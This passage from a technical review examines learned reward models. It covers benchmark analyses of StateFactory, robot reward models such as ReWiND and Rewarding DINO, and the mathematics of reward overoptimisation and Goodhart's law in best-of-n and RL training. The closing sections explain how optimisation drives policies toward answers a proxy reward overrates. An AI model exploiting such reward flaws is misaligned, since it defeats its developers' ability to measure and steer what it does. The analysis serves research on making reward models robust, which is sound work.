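Shen and colleagues use only the correlation. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which computes rewards from images, proves that this is enough when a reward depends only on the state reached, because removing the shaping then only subtracts a constant. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) describes a problem that using only the correlation also avoids, which is that the full procedure needs scores for transitions outside a learned reward's training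 data, where they may be inaccurate.

Comparing rewards directly can reveal faults that don't show in a trained policy's behaviour. In an example by Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The policy goes to A either way, so the mistake has no effect until A is out of reach.

The result still depends on which transitions the comparison includes. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimising the wrong reward, but only if those transitions cover what the best policies would do. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss when any pair of policies is allowed, not only the best ones.

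### The benchmark and the two headline figures

The RewardPrediction benchmark contains 2,454 runs in five domains: household tasks (AlfWorld), school science experiments (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop), block stacking (BlocksWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld). Half the runs are successful demonstrations, and each is paired with a run in which an agent takes random actions on the same task.

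In a successful run, the true reward usually rises in equal steps to 1. For example, one demonstration puts a hot potato on the dining table in six actions, and walking to the microwave raises the reward as much as heating the potato does. In most random runs, the true reward stays at 0. Up to three random steps at the start or end of a demonstration make its length less informative.

These runs differ greatly. The random agent wanders between drawers and cabinets, while an agent that fails in practice may do most of the task correctly and make one mistake. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about such near misses.

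The table gives EPIC distances, where lower is better.

| Evaluator | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop | BlocksWorld | TextWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that rises with time | 0.532 | 0.508 | 0.535 | 0.589 | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| VLWM-critic | 0.823 | 0.673 | 0.636 | 0.663 | 0.896 | 0.738 |
| Judge (gpt-oss-20b) | 0.366 | 0.391 | 0.374 | 0.363 | 0.115 | 0.322 |
| Reward model trained on all five domains | 0.178 | 0.283 | 0.285 | 0.489 | 0.177 | 0.282 |
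| StateFactory | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.286 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.297 |

Shen and colleagues report a distance 60% lower than that of VLWM-critic, a 1-billion-parameter reward model trained on other data. But VLWM-critic's distance was 0.738, which is worse than the 0.71 expected from a score unrelated to the true reward, so its scores tended to fall as the true reward rose. In TextWorld, reversing the sign of its scores would have lowered the distance from 0.896 to 0.44 or less. A score that rises steadily in every run, whatever the agent does, also did better than VLWM-critic, with a distance of 0.540. The 60% figure is therefore weak evidence against trained reward models in general.

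The other headline figure is a distance 8% lower than the judge's, which corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.79 to 0.82. This comparison is fairer because both methods use the same language model. The judge did better in BlocksWorld and TextWorld, where tasks are easier to reconstruct from the goal or resemble a checklist, according to Shen and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues also trained reward models with 1.5 billion parameters on the benchmark's own domains. Models trained on one domain averaged 0.287 on that domain and 0.600 on the other four, an increase of 109%, though Shen and colleagues report 138%. A model trained on all five domains averaged 0.282, slightly better than StateFactory. The case for StateFactory therefore depends on its performance in domains without training examples, but the experiments don't test the five-domain model on a sixth domain.

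### Structure, language model and text encoder

To measure what the structure adds, Shen and colleagues kept the language model and the encoder fixed and changed only the form of the state description.

| State description | WebShop | BlocksWorld | Average of five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Relevant facts as separate sentences | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Sentences grouped by object | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
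| Separate attributes for each object | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

About half of the improvement, 0.14 out of 0.27, comes from having the language model select relevant facts, before any grouping. The rest comes from structuring those facts. Grouping by object helped most in BlocksWorld, but in AlfWorld it raised the distance slightly, from 0.31 to 0.33. Separating attributes helped most in WebShop. Shen and colleagues explain that a phrase such as "blue mug on the table" mixes colour with location in one vector, so a change of location is harder to detect.

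The structure works only with a capable language model. The next table compares StateFactory with a judge that uses the same model.

| Language model | Judge | StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort | 0.322 | 0.297 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 0.324 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.349 with reasoning, 0.424 without | 0.58 |

StateFactory beats the judge only in the first row. With Qwen3-14B, it does worse than the score that simply rises with time. Less reasoning barely affects the gpt-oss-20b judge but makes StateFactory 0.06 worse. This may be because StateFactory carries its description forward, so an early extraction error can distort every later reward. StateFactory also prompts the model three times per step, while the judge prompts it once, so part of StateFactory's lead in the first row may come from extra computation.

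The choice of text encoder mattered less. Four of the five encoders gave average distances between 0.30 and 0.33. The fifth, embeddinggemma-300m, gave 0.45 and tended to group sentences by topic. It placed "The tissuebox 1 is examined" closer to a sentence about the box being on a side table than to a paraphrase about holding it under the lamp. Shen and colleagues chose their encoder by its results on this benchmark, so StateFactory was somewhat tuned to it, even though it had no training.

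Errors in inferring the goal added only slightly to the average distance, which fell from 0.30 to 0.28 when Shen and colleagues replaced the inferred goal with the demonstration's actual final state. Some of the remaining distance may be unavoidable, because the true reward rises when the agent walks to the microwave, even though the potato's attributes stay the same.

StateFactory's reward therefore still depends on learning, but the learned part describes a run instead of scoring it. The method relies on two networks that other developers trained on large amounts of text.

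### What the gains in success measure

Shen and colleagues also used the rewards to guide an agent. Their baseline was ReAct, an agent that writes down a thought and then chooses an action without using a reward.

| Domain | ReAct | ReAct with StateFactory | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% | 21.64 |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% | 12.40 |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% | 8.00 |

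The version with StateFactory differs from the baseline in several ways. A language model first shortlists three actions, or five in ScienceWorld. The system predicts the state after each action and scores the action by how much closer that state is to the goal, minus a penalty for repetition. The agent sees these scores before it chooses. Shortlisting and the penalty could raise the success rate on their own, since ReAct agents often get stuck in loops. The experiment doesn't include the same procedure with random scores or with the judge's scores, so the gains show that the combined changes help, but not that StateFactory's rewards are better than the judge's.

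The only evidence for planning by tree search, which simulates actions before taking them, is one example in which the agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp. Walking back to the desk with the CD raised the reward by 0.31, more than switching on the lamp (0.22) or picking up the CD (0.12). The agent succeeded but took several redundant steps.

### Goals that a final state doesn't capture

The method suits most of the benchmark's goals because they describe a final arrangement of objects. Other goals are harder for it, as some variations on the mug example show.

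Suppose the instruction is to put a clean mug in the cupboard without opening the fridge. One agent never touches the fridge, and another opens and closes it. Both finish with the same objects in the same places, so both get the full reward. To distinguish them, the state would need an attribute that records part of the history, such as "has been opened". StateFactory could store such an attribute, but it prompts the model to replace outdated facts, so "closed" would normally overwrite "open".

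ScienceWorld has a prohibition of this kind, a 100-point penalty for focusing on the wrong object. Shen and colleagues set such penalties to 0 in the benchmark. In the planning experiment, they added a warning about the penalty to the prompt used to shortlist actions, so avoiding the mistake doesn't depend on the reward.

A reward computed from objects and their attributes can't check whether the agent washed a mug gently, because the mug ends up clean either way and AlfWorld's messages report what the agent did but not how. Tasks that require actions in a certain order can also cause problems. The prompt tells the model to keep each goal after the agent achieves it, so if the task is to heat the mug and then cool it, a model that follows this literally will require the mug to be both hot and cool, and the reward can't reach 1.

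The extractor can also leave out the attribute that matters. Suppose the goal is an undamaged mug in the cupboard, but the mug is cracked. The prompt tells the model to exclude any fact whose relevance is uncertain, so the state may list only cleanliness and location. The goal attribute "condition" then has no counterpart. The method always picks the closest label, perhaps cleanliness, so it compares "The mug is undamaged" with "The mug is clean". If their similarity were 0.6 and the location matched perfectly, the reward would be 0.8 whether or not the mug was cracked. If the goal description also omits the condition, the cracked mug gets the full reward. A judge that reads the whole history would still have the sentence about the crack, though it might overlook it.

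## Robot reward models on tasks they were not trained on

StateFactory read its objects from text messages, but a robot usually has only camera images. A hand-written reward often needs exact object positions that only a simulator supplies. Most robot reward models therefore learn to score a recording directly, given an instruction such as "open the red trash bin".

### Progress as a substitute for success

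Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, because robotics groups collect them to teach policies by imitation and tend to discard failed attempts. The fraction of the recording that has elapsed serves as a label for each frame, so nobody has to score the frames by hand. In a demonstration of 10 frames, frame 4 gets 0.4 and frame 10 gets 1. A model that learns these labels scores every moment, which gives a policy more feedback than a single score at the end.

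The label measures elapsed time, though, which even in demonstrations only roughly matches how much of the task is done. If, in two 10-second demonstrations, one person grasps a cup after 4 seconds and another after 7, the same state gets the labels 0.4 and 0.7, and a model that minimises squared error learns to predict about 0.55.

The larger problem is that successful recordings contain no dropped cups, wrong objects or attempts that stop halfway, so training never penalises a model for giving these high scores. A model can fit every demonstration by recognising how close the cup is to the plate, or how long the recording has been running.

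The usual test of a robot reward model measures how well its scores correlate with time on successful recordings, so it can't distinguish a model that tracks task progress from one that tracks only elapsed time. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own benchmark, applied this test to a control that scores by elapsed time alone. The control scored a perfect 1.000, higher than every real evaluator.

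### How ReWiND makes failures out of successes

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the free label while teaching the reward model that progress can be lost. The model uses two frozen encoders, DINOv2 for images and a small sentence encoder for instructions. A four-layer transformer combines their vectors and scores each frame without using later ones.

The training data include about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the environment where the robot will work. A language model writes 5 to 10 alternative instructions for each of these tasks. The data also include about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection from many kinds of robot.

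For a recording o of T frames with instruction z, and a recording o′ of some unrelated task, the progress loss is

Σ (R(o₁…oₜ, z) − t/T)² + Σ (R(o′₁…o′ₜ, z))²

where both sums run over the frames. The second sum teaches the model to give a score of 0 when the recording doesn't match the instruction. Unlike ordinary preference pairs, this forces the model to use the prompt.

ReWiND imitates failure by playing a demonstration forward to a random frame i and then backward for k frames, with labels that fall during the reversal. If the reversal starts just after the gripper closes on a cup, the result looks like a robot that grasped the cup and let go. With 10 frames, i = 6 and k = 3, the labels rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then drop to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that only counted frames would predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three, for a total squared error of 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.56.

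The transformer needs some information about order, since pushing a drawer shut looks like pulling it open in reverse. But numbering every frame would let it infer progress from the numbers, so ReWiND marks only the first frame. This makes counting frames harder, but the transformer could still do it because the marked frame makes up a smaller share of the input as the recording gets longer.

### ReWiND on unseen tasks

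Zhang and colleagues tested the rewards on 17 unseen tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The unseen tasks look like the training tasks but need new motions, such as closing a door after training on opening it. On successful demonstrations, the rank correlation between reward and time was 0.79. The next best model, Video-Language Critic (VLC), which learns to score later frames higher, reached 0.62.

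A harder test used recordings of policies at various stages of training, sorted into failures, near-successes and successes. ReWiND's average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.82, which would result, for example, from ordering all three groups correctly on 11 of the 17 tasks and swapping two neighbouring groups on the other 6. VLC scored −0.18, so it tended to get the order wrong despite its good correlation with time.

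Zhang and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method:

| Version | Correlation with time on unseen demonstrations | Ranking of failures, near-successes and successes |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| No reversed recordings | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| No extra instructions | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| No Open X-Embodiment data | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Every frame numbered | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No demonstrations from Meta-World | 0.77 | 0.18 |

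Numbering every frame improved the correlation with time but worsened the ranking, as would be expected if the model had begun to rely on the frame numbers. Removing the Meta-World demonstrations hardly changed the correlation with time but almost eliminated the model's ability to rank. ReWiND could therefore judge failures at new tasks only in a familiar environment.

Varying the wording of the instructions reduced performance less. With four instructions per task, the average correlation with time was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for VLC. Without the extra training instructions, the 0.74 fell to 0.52.

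The policy experiments used eight unseen Meta-World tasks, chosen because the starting policy already behaved reasonably on them. After 100,000 steps of practice, the success rate was 79% with ReWiND and about 40% with VLC. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. With three runs per task, a policy could fail every run on two of the eight tasks without lowering the mean.

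During practice, the policy also received a separate signal whenever it succeeded. A policy trained on that signal alone stayed near zero, so the learned reward clearly helped, but the 79% doesn't measure what the learned reward could do alone. Zhang and colleagues consider these results well aligned with the reward tests. That holds for ReWiND, but VLC was the best of the other methods at training policies even though it was worse at ranking failures than LIV, a fine-tuned model that scored 0.47.

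On a real robot with two small arms, an hour of practice with ReWiND raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%, while practice with VLC raised it from 8% to 10%. A person again supplied the success signal. The averages include two tasks from the training data, separating cups and folding a towel. The other three tasks each tested a different kind of shift: opening a bin amid clutter, putting a cup on a plate (which needed a new sequence of actions), and putting "the fruit-colored object" in a box.

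Zhang and colleagues report that the range of scores varies between unseen tasks, so a fixed threshold can't be used to detect when a task is complete. They also found that rewards matched progress poorly in a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate, which they attribute to a hidden sponge, poor camera angles and the absence of two-armed robots from Open X-Embodiment. Training the encoders might help with unusual scenes, but it sometimes hurt generalisation in early experiments, much as ordinary training on small preference datasets did for text reward models.

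### Rewarding DINO and three kinds of shift

Progress labels also tie a reward to one way of doing a task. If the demonstrator moves the arm away from a drawer before closing the drawer, a progress model learns to reward moving away. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking labels from reward functions that the simulator's designers had written. Its recordings include expert and random behaviour, so the model also trains on states that no demonstrator would reach.

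The model receives two camera images of a single moment and an instruction, which frozen encoders process. It receives no earlier frames, so it can't use elapsed time. It learns from pairs of moments using a Bradley-Terry loss in which the score difference is divided by a constant. The data cover 24 simulated tasks, nearly all from Meta-World+, a revised version of Meta-World.

Krack and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of moments and rank correlation within each recording. They measured the correlation with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if all pairs are in the right order and −1 if all are reversed.

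| Shift | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of a known task | Down 0.2 points | Down 0.018 |
| New task, closing a drawer | From 93% to 51% | From 0.82 to 0.47 |
| New task, expert recordings only | Not given | From 0.94 to 0.72 |
| Simulation to a real robot | Not measured | Not measured |

New wordings of the tasks had almost no effect, but this was a mild test because the training already included several phrasings of each task. Jeung and colleagues reworded actions as descriptions of an end state, and this caused far more trouble for other robot reward models.

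Closing a drawer should be one of the easier new tasks, because the model had trained on opening a drawer and on closing doors and windows. It still ranked pairs of moments no better than guessing. The model did much better on expert recordings, with a tau of 0.72, which means it ordered about 86% of pairs correctly if there were no ties.

Krack and colleagues blame the random recordings, in which the designers' reward for this task is almost always zero while the model's scores vary. This may not fully explain it, because their accuracy measure leaves out pairs in which the designers' rewards are nearly equal. If they applied that rule here, most of the remaining pairs probably contrasted a closed drawer with an open one, which should have been easy for the model to tell apart. Their conclusion that the rewards generalise across task variations therefore holds only for expert behaviour,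 but a policy that learns from scratch starts out acting almost at random.

To test transfer to a real robot, the model was trained on a simulated cube-picking task and then scored real expert recordings of the same task. There were no true rewards to compare the scores with, so the evidence is a plot of scores that look plausible. All the recordings showed successful attempts, so a score that rose with time would also have looked plausible.

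The model also helped train policies from scratch on eight simulated tasks, where it supplemented a success signal. The model had already trained on all eight, so this experiment doesn't test transfer to new tasks.

### Failures that look like progress

The most direct evidence against current robot reward models comes from failures of real robots. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that developers need far more recordings of bad behaviour. They tested ReWiND and two evaluators built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. One, GVL, uses a general model (here GPT-5) to estimate progress. The other, Robo-Dopamine, is a model fine-tuned to score robots.

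The recordings came from RoboArena, a project in which several policies attempt the same task on the same robot from similar starting positions. A person then scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues checked whether the reward model ranked every pair of attempts with different human scores in the same order as the person did.

The three models' rankings matched the human ranking for 72% to 77% of pairs on picking up and placing objects. The match rate was in the low to mid 60s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and only 52% to 62% on tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

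In two recordings, the reward continued to rise as the robot failed, because the arm kept moving much as it would in a successful attempt. In one, the robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl, but it hit the bowl. In the other, it poured nuts from a cup and spilled some beside the plate. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they are consistent with the low accuracy on complex tasks.

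Some features of the test may have made the models look worse than they are, though they don't explain why the reward rose while nuts landed on the table. Tian and colleagues summed each recording's rewards over all its frames, so a slow attempt could outscore a quick success. They also trained ReWiND only on Open X-Embodiment, although its developers had found that it ranks failures badly without demonstrations from the environment where it will be used. Attempts at complex tasks may also differ in subtler ways, and people might rank them less consistently too.

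Tian and colleagues then added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining it. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding video improved accuracy by about 8% on the simpler tasks. Accuracy on pouring and tool use rose by about 10%, but only when the examples also included a reward for each moment of the failure. To get these rewards, they had GVL score each pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference.

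The examples of failure came from the same tasks as the recordings GVL had to score, so the gains are evidence that such examples help an evaluator on those tasks, but not that they would help it recognise failure at a new task. Tian and colleagues also didn't try giving it successful recordings with rewards attached, which might have helped simply by showing how to use the scale.

### Larger models and the direction of change

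Liang and colleagues tested a wider range of evaluators on a wider range of failures, but did not include ReWiND or Rewarding DINO. Their benchmark has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved or lost, which gives a reference score that can fall as well as rise. The researchers then checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the reference over 17,381 one-second steps in which the reference changed.

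The reference fell in only 9.8% of these steps, so an evaluator that always predicts a rise would score well on plain accuracy. Liang and colleagues therefore used Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the evaluator predicts. Always predicting a rise gives a Macro-F1 of 0.474, and half of the 18 specialised evaluators that received one camera view scored lower.

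Four series of specialised models came in two sizes. The larger model's Macro-F1 differed from the smaller one's by between −0.007 and +0.027. The table gives F1 for falls alone and the rank agreement between the final scores and how complete each attempt actually was. The smaller model's result comes first.

| Series | Parameters (billions) | F1 for falls | Agreement on final scores |
|---|---|---|---|
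| VLAC | 2 and 8 | 0.171 and 0.169 | 0.093 and 0.120 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 3 and 8 | 0.202 and 0.211 | 0.113 and 0.263 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 | 4 and 8 | 0.242 and 0.226 | 0.311 and 0.280 |
| RynnValue | 4 and 8 | 0.235 and 0.236 | 0.419 and 0.390 |

Model size made almost no difference to how well these models detected setbacks, although larger models in the first Robo-Dopamine series were noticeably better at ranking finished attempts. The evidence covers only four series, and the largest increase in size was fourfold.

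Among the general-purpose models, by contrast, the more capable ones did better. When they compared two moments at a time, Claude Haiku 5.5 had a Macro-F1 of 0.509, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 0.553 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.603. These models may differ in much more than size, but a more capable base model might still help. The results for the specialised models show only that making one larger, without changing what it learns from, did little to help it detect setbacks.

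The final scores were more useful than the moment-to-moment ones. When each evaluator picked the attempt with the highest final score, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete one for 85% of tasks and Flora-Rewarder for 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. An evaluator can therefore be good enough to select finished attempts and still give poor feedback during practice. The benchmark groups its results by type of failure, not by whether an evaluator had trained on similar tasks, so it provides less evidence about unseen tasks than about unfamiliar mistakes.

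### Failure data or better representations

Better representations can't make up for missing failure labels. An encoder may separate spilled nuts from nuts on the plate perfectly, but a reward model trained only on successful recordings won't learn to score the spill lower. ReWiND's ablations support this, since removing the artificial failures hurt its ranking of policy attempts more than removing all of Open X-Embodiment did.

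Artificial failures cover only some of what can go wrong. Liang and colleagues point out that real setbacks unfold forward in time. For example, a reversed recording of pouring nuts shows them flying up into the cup, but it doesn't show them spilling onto the table.

Training on real failures seems to help, but it matters which ones the data contain. VLAC-Cut trained on recordings with failures, setbacks and recoveries, and its F1 for falls, 0.272, was the highest of any specialised evaluator with one camera view. Yet it gave half of the failed attempts in one test a final score typical of successes, and it detected only 15% of the falls in which the robot undid something it had already achieved. Robometer, which also trained on failed attempts, had a lower F1 for falls (0.214), but it gave only 9% of the failed attempts a final score typical of successes and detected 55% of the falls that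 undid an achievement. The two models differ in design as well as data, so the comparison can't show which kind of failure data is best.

Misplaced objects were especially hard to detect. The grasp, movement and release all look right, and the mistake is visible only when the placement is compared with the instruction. General-purpose models detected dropped objects at well above their usual rate of predicting a fall, but they detected wrong placements at barely above that rate.

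Some failures happen out of the camera's view, and an evaluator can't see them however many examples it has trained on. Macro-F1 fell for 24 of 26 evaluators when the views hid the decisive evidence. Extra cameras raised it by 0.072 to 0.101 for the four Robo-Dopamine models, although part of that gain may arise because these models are designed for several views and do worse when one view is repeated. Tian and colleagues answer a similar objection, that touch and force sensors are missing, by arguing that people can judge these attempts without them. That is a fair answer about touch, but it doesn't cover hidden views, because people can't judge a spill they can't see either.

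They also consider having the reward model output uncertainty estimates, instead of having developers collect recordings of failures. They argue that these estimates would be difficult to check, because a developer with only successful recordings can hardly measure how often the model mistakes failure for success.

Rewarding DINO is the main evidence against relying on failure data alone. It used a strong image encoder and trained on 24 tasks with exact rewards and plenty of aimless behaviour, but on the new drawer task it still had the most trouble with random behaviour. The evidence therefore favours adding real failures first, spread over many tasks, with camera views that show what went wrong. Nobody has yet tested this combination by training one model with and without real failures, using weaker and stronger encoders, and scoring it on tasks absent from both training sets.

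## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward

In most of the cases so far, an evaluator's mistakes didn't affect which instances it scored. That changes when a policy trains on the scores or a user keeps the highest-scoring answer. Both favour answers that the evaluator overrates, so optimisation itself causes distribution shift.

### Why selection favours overrated answers

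Suppose a proxy score P is the gold reward G plus an error N, where G and N are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. Among high-scoring answers, the average error is positive, because an answer can get a high score from a high gold reward, a positive error, or both.

For two such variables, the average of G at a given value of P lies on a straight line through zero. Its slope is the covariance of G and P divided by the variance of P. The covariance is Var(G), because N is independent of G, and the variance of P is Var(G) + Var(N). At a proxy score p, the average gold reward is therefore

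p × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

If the gold reward and the noise both have a variance of 1, an answer with a proxy score of 3 has an average gold reward of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. If the noise variance is 4, as it might be on unfamiliar instances, the average gold reward is only 0.6.

The same model gives the results of best-of-n selection:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy, noise variance 1 | Gold, noise variance 1 | Proxy, noise variance 4 | Gold, noise variance 4 |
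|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |

When the noise is independent and normal, more of it makes the proxy more misleading, and the gap between proxy and gold reward widens as n grows. But the gold reward keeps rising, because the slope is positive at any noise variance.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the harm from errors in a learned reward depends on how they relate to the kind of answer that optimisation favours. A constant error does no harm, since it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

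### How the gold reward can fall

Suppose the proxy exactly matches the gold reward on 99.9% of a policy's answers, and those rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 0.1% share a quirk that makes their gold reward 0, but the proxy scores each of them 2.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a quirky answer wins | Average proxy score | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
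| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 3.2% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.63 | 0.37 |

Choosing the answer with the highest proxy reward from a small sample mostly finds better ordinary answers. As the sample grows, there are fewer improvements left to find among ordinary answers, and sampling more mainly raises the chance of including a quirky answer that the proxy overrates. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the gold reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

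Overoptimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A common cause is a pattern that holds in the training data but fails outside it. For example, a policy rewarded for length can write answers far longer than any in the training data. Researchers call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, and call the effect of pure noise regressional Goodhart.

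### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked a policy's performance throughout its optimisation against a learned reward. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they reserved 10% of these for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

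To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used KL divergence. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimised policy writes, so it is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
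- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit declines. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β), when d = α/(2β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which means choosing among about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the peak reward and moves it to d = 4, or about 24 million answers.

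Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so its fit above n = 1,000 is a prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which means it can't hold near the start of training.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, though the effect was less regular. Reward models of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data improved them substantially, but making four passes through the same data was no better than making a single pass.

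A 6-billion-parameter policy gave better answers than a smaller one before optimisation and gained less from it, but the gold reward for both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two policy sizes.

They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal noise can't produce it. They infer this from the shape of the curves; the experiment didn't identify which features the proxies overrated. The gold model was also a reward model from the same family as the proxies. If it shared their faults, the experiment understated the decline. The experiment also couldn't detect any difference between the gold model and what people actually want.

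A common precaution is to subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. In this experiment, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold reward. It had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues note that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so a KL limit that suits one method can't simply be applied to the other.

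### How much optimisation the data can support

The 2022 curves don't show how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain grows as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence.

The two parts come from two separate limits. Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Raising their average by s costs at least s²/2σ² in KL divergence, so a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data impose the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and only a fraction p of these may be relevant to a new prompt. The policy can at best pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of m normal draws lies at most σ√(2 ln m) above the average.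 Together these give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

If K is much smaller than ln(pM), the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused, and if K is much larger, the data don't support the extra movement. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling that number adds ln 2, about 0.7, which for best-of-n means choosing among twice as many answers.

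The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%. Doubling its value at 600 would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion.

To test the formula, Aouad and his co-authors used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, and they varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3% and a straight line in M 57.1%.

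The data therefore clearly support logarithmic growth, but for the smallest proxy they aren't enough to distinguish ln M from its square root. With noisy labels, ln M even fitted that proxy slightly better. With noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies.

The theory treats each answer's quality as unrelated to that of any other, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset. But a reward model is useful because it generalises to such answers, and the experiment tested it only on new ones. Aouad and colleagues represent generalisation by the fraction p but don't measure p, so the formula shows how to change the budget as data grow but not where to set it. It also describes a ceiling that levels off as K increases, so the fall in gold reward beyond the peak still needs a separate explanation, such as the quirky answers above.

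### Accurate on test data, harmful when optimised

The proxy with the quirk would pass any ordinary accuracy test. If a developer draws pairs of answers from the starting policy, 99.8% of the pairs contain no quirky answer, so the proxy's pairwise accuracy is 99.8%. Yet a policy trained to maximise the proxy writes only quirky answers and gets a gold reward of 0, although a reward of almost 1 was possible. Regret is the difference between the best available policy's gold reward and the trained policy's.

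Higher accuracy of this kind doesn't solve the problem. If only 0.001% of answers had the quirk, accuracy would rise to 99.998%, but the fully optimised policy would be just as bad and would only take longer to find. This is because accuracy weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the test data, whereas optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, however rare they were at first.

Fluri and colleagues show in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret for a policy optimised against it. The reason, which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues also give in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is that optimisation moves the policy away from the distribution on which the reward model was accurate.

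Limiting KL divergence helps in this example, but only partly. Always writing an answer that had a 0.1% chance gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A limit of 1 rules that out but still allows the quirk in about 22% of answers. That limit would also stop the policy from concentrating on the very best ordinary answers, even with a perfect reward model.

Another response is pessimism, which lowers the score of answers for which the training data provide little evidence. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on an ordinary fitted reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic version succeeds. The proof requires the data to cover the relevant answers well enough, so pessimism can't make up for missing data. Pessimism also means passing over good answers because they are unusual.

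### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. If the answers the policy is likely to write all score almost the same, reinforcement learning hardly changes the policy.

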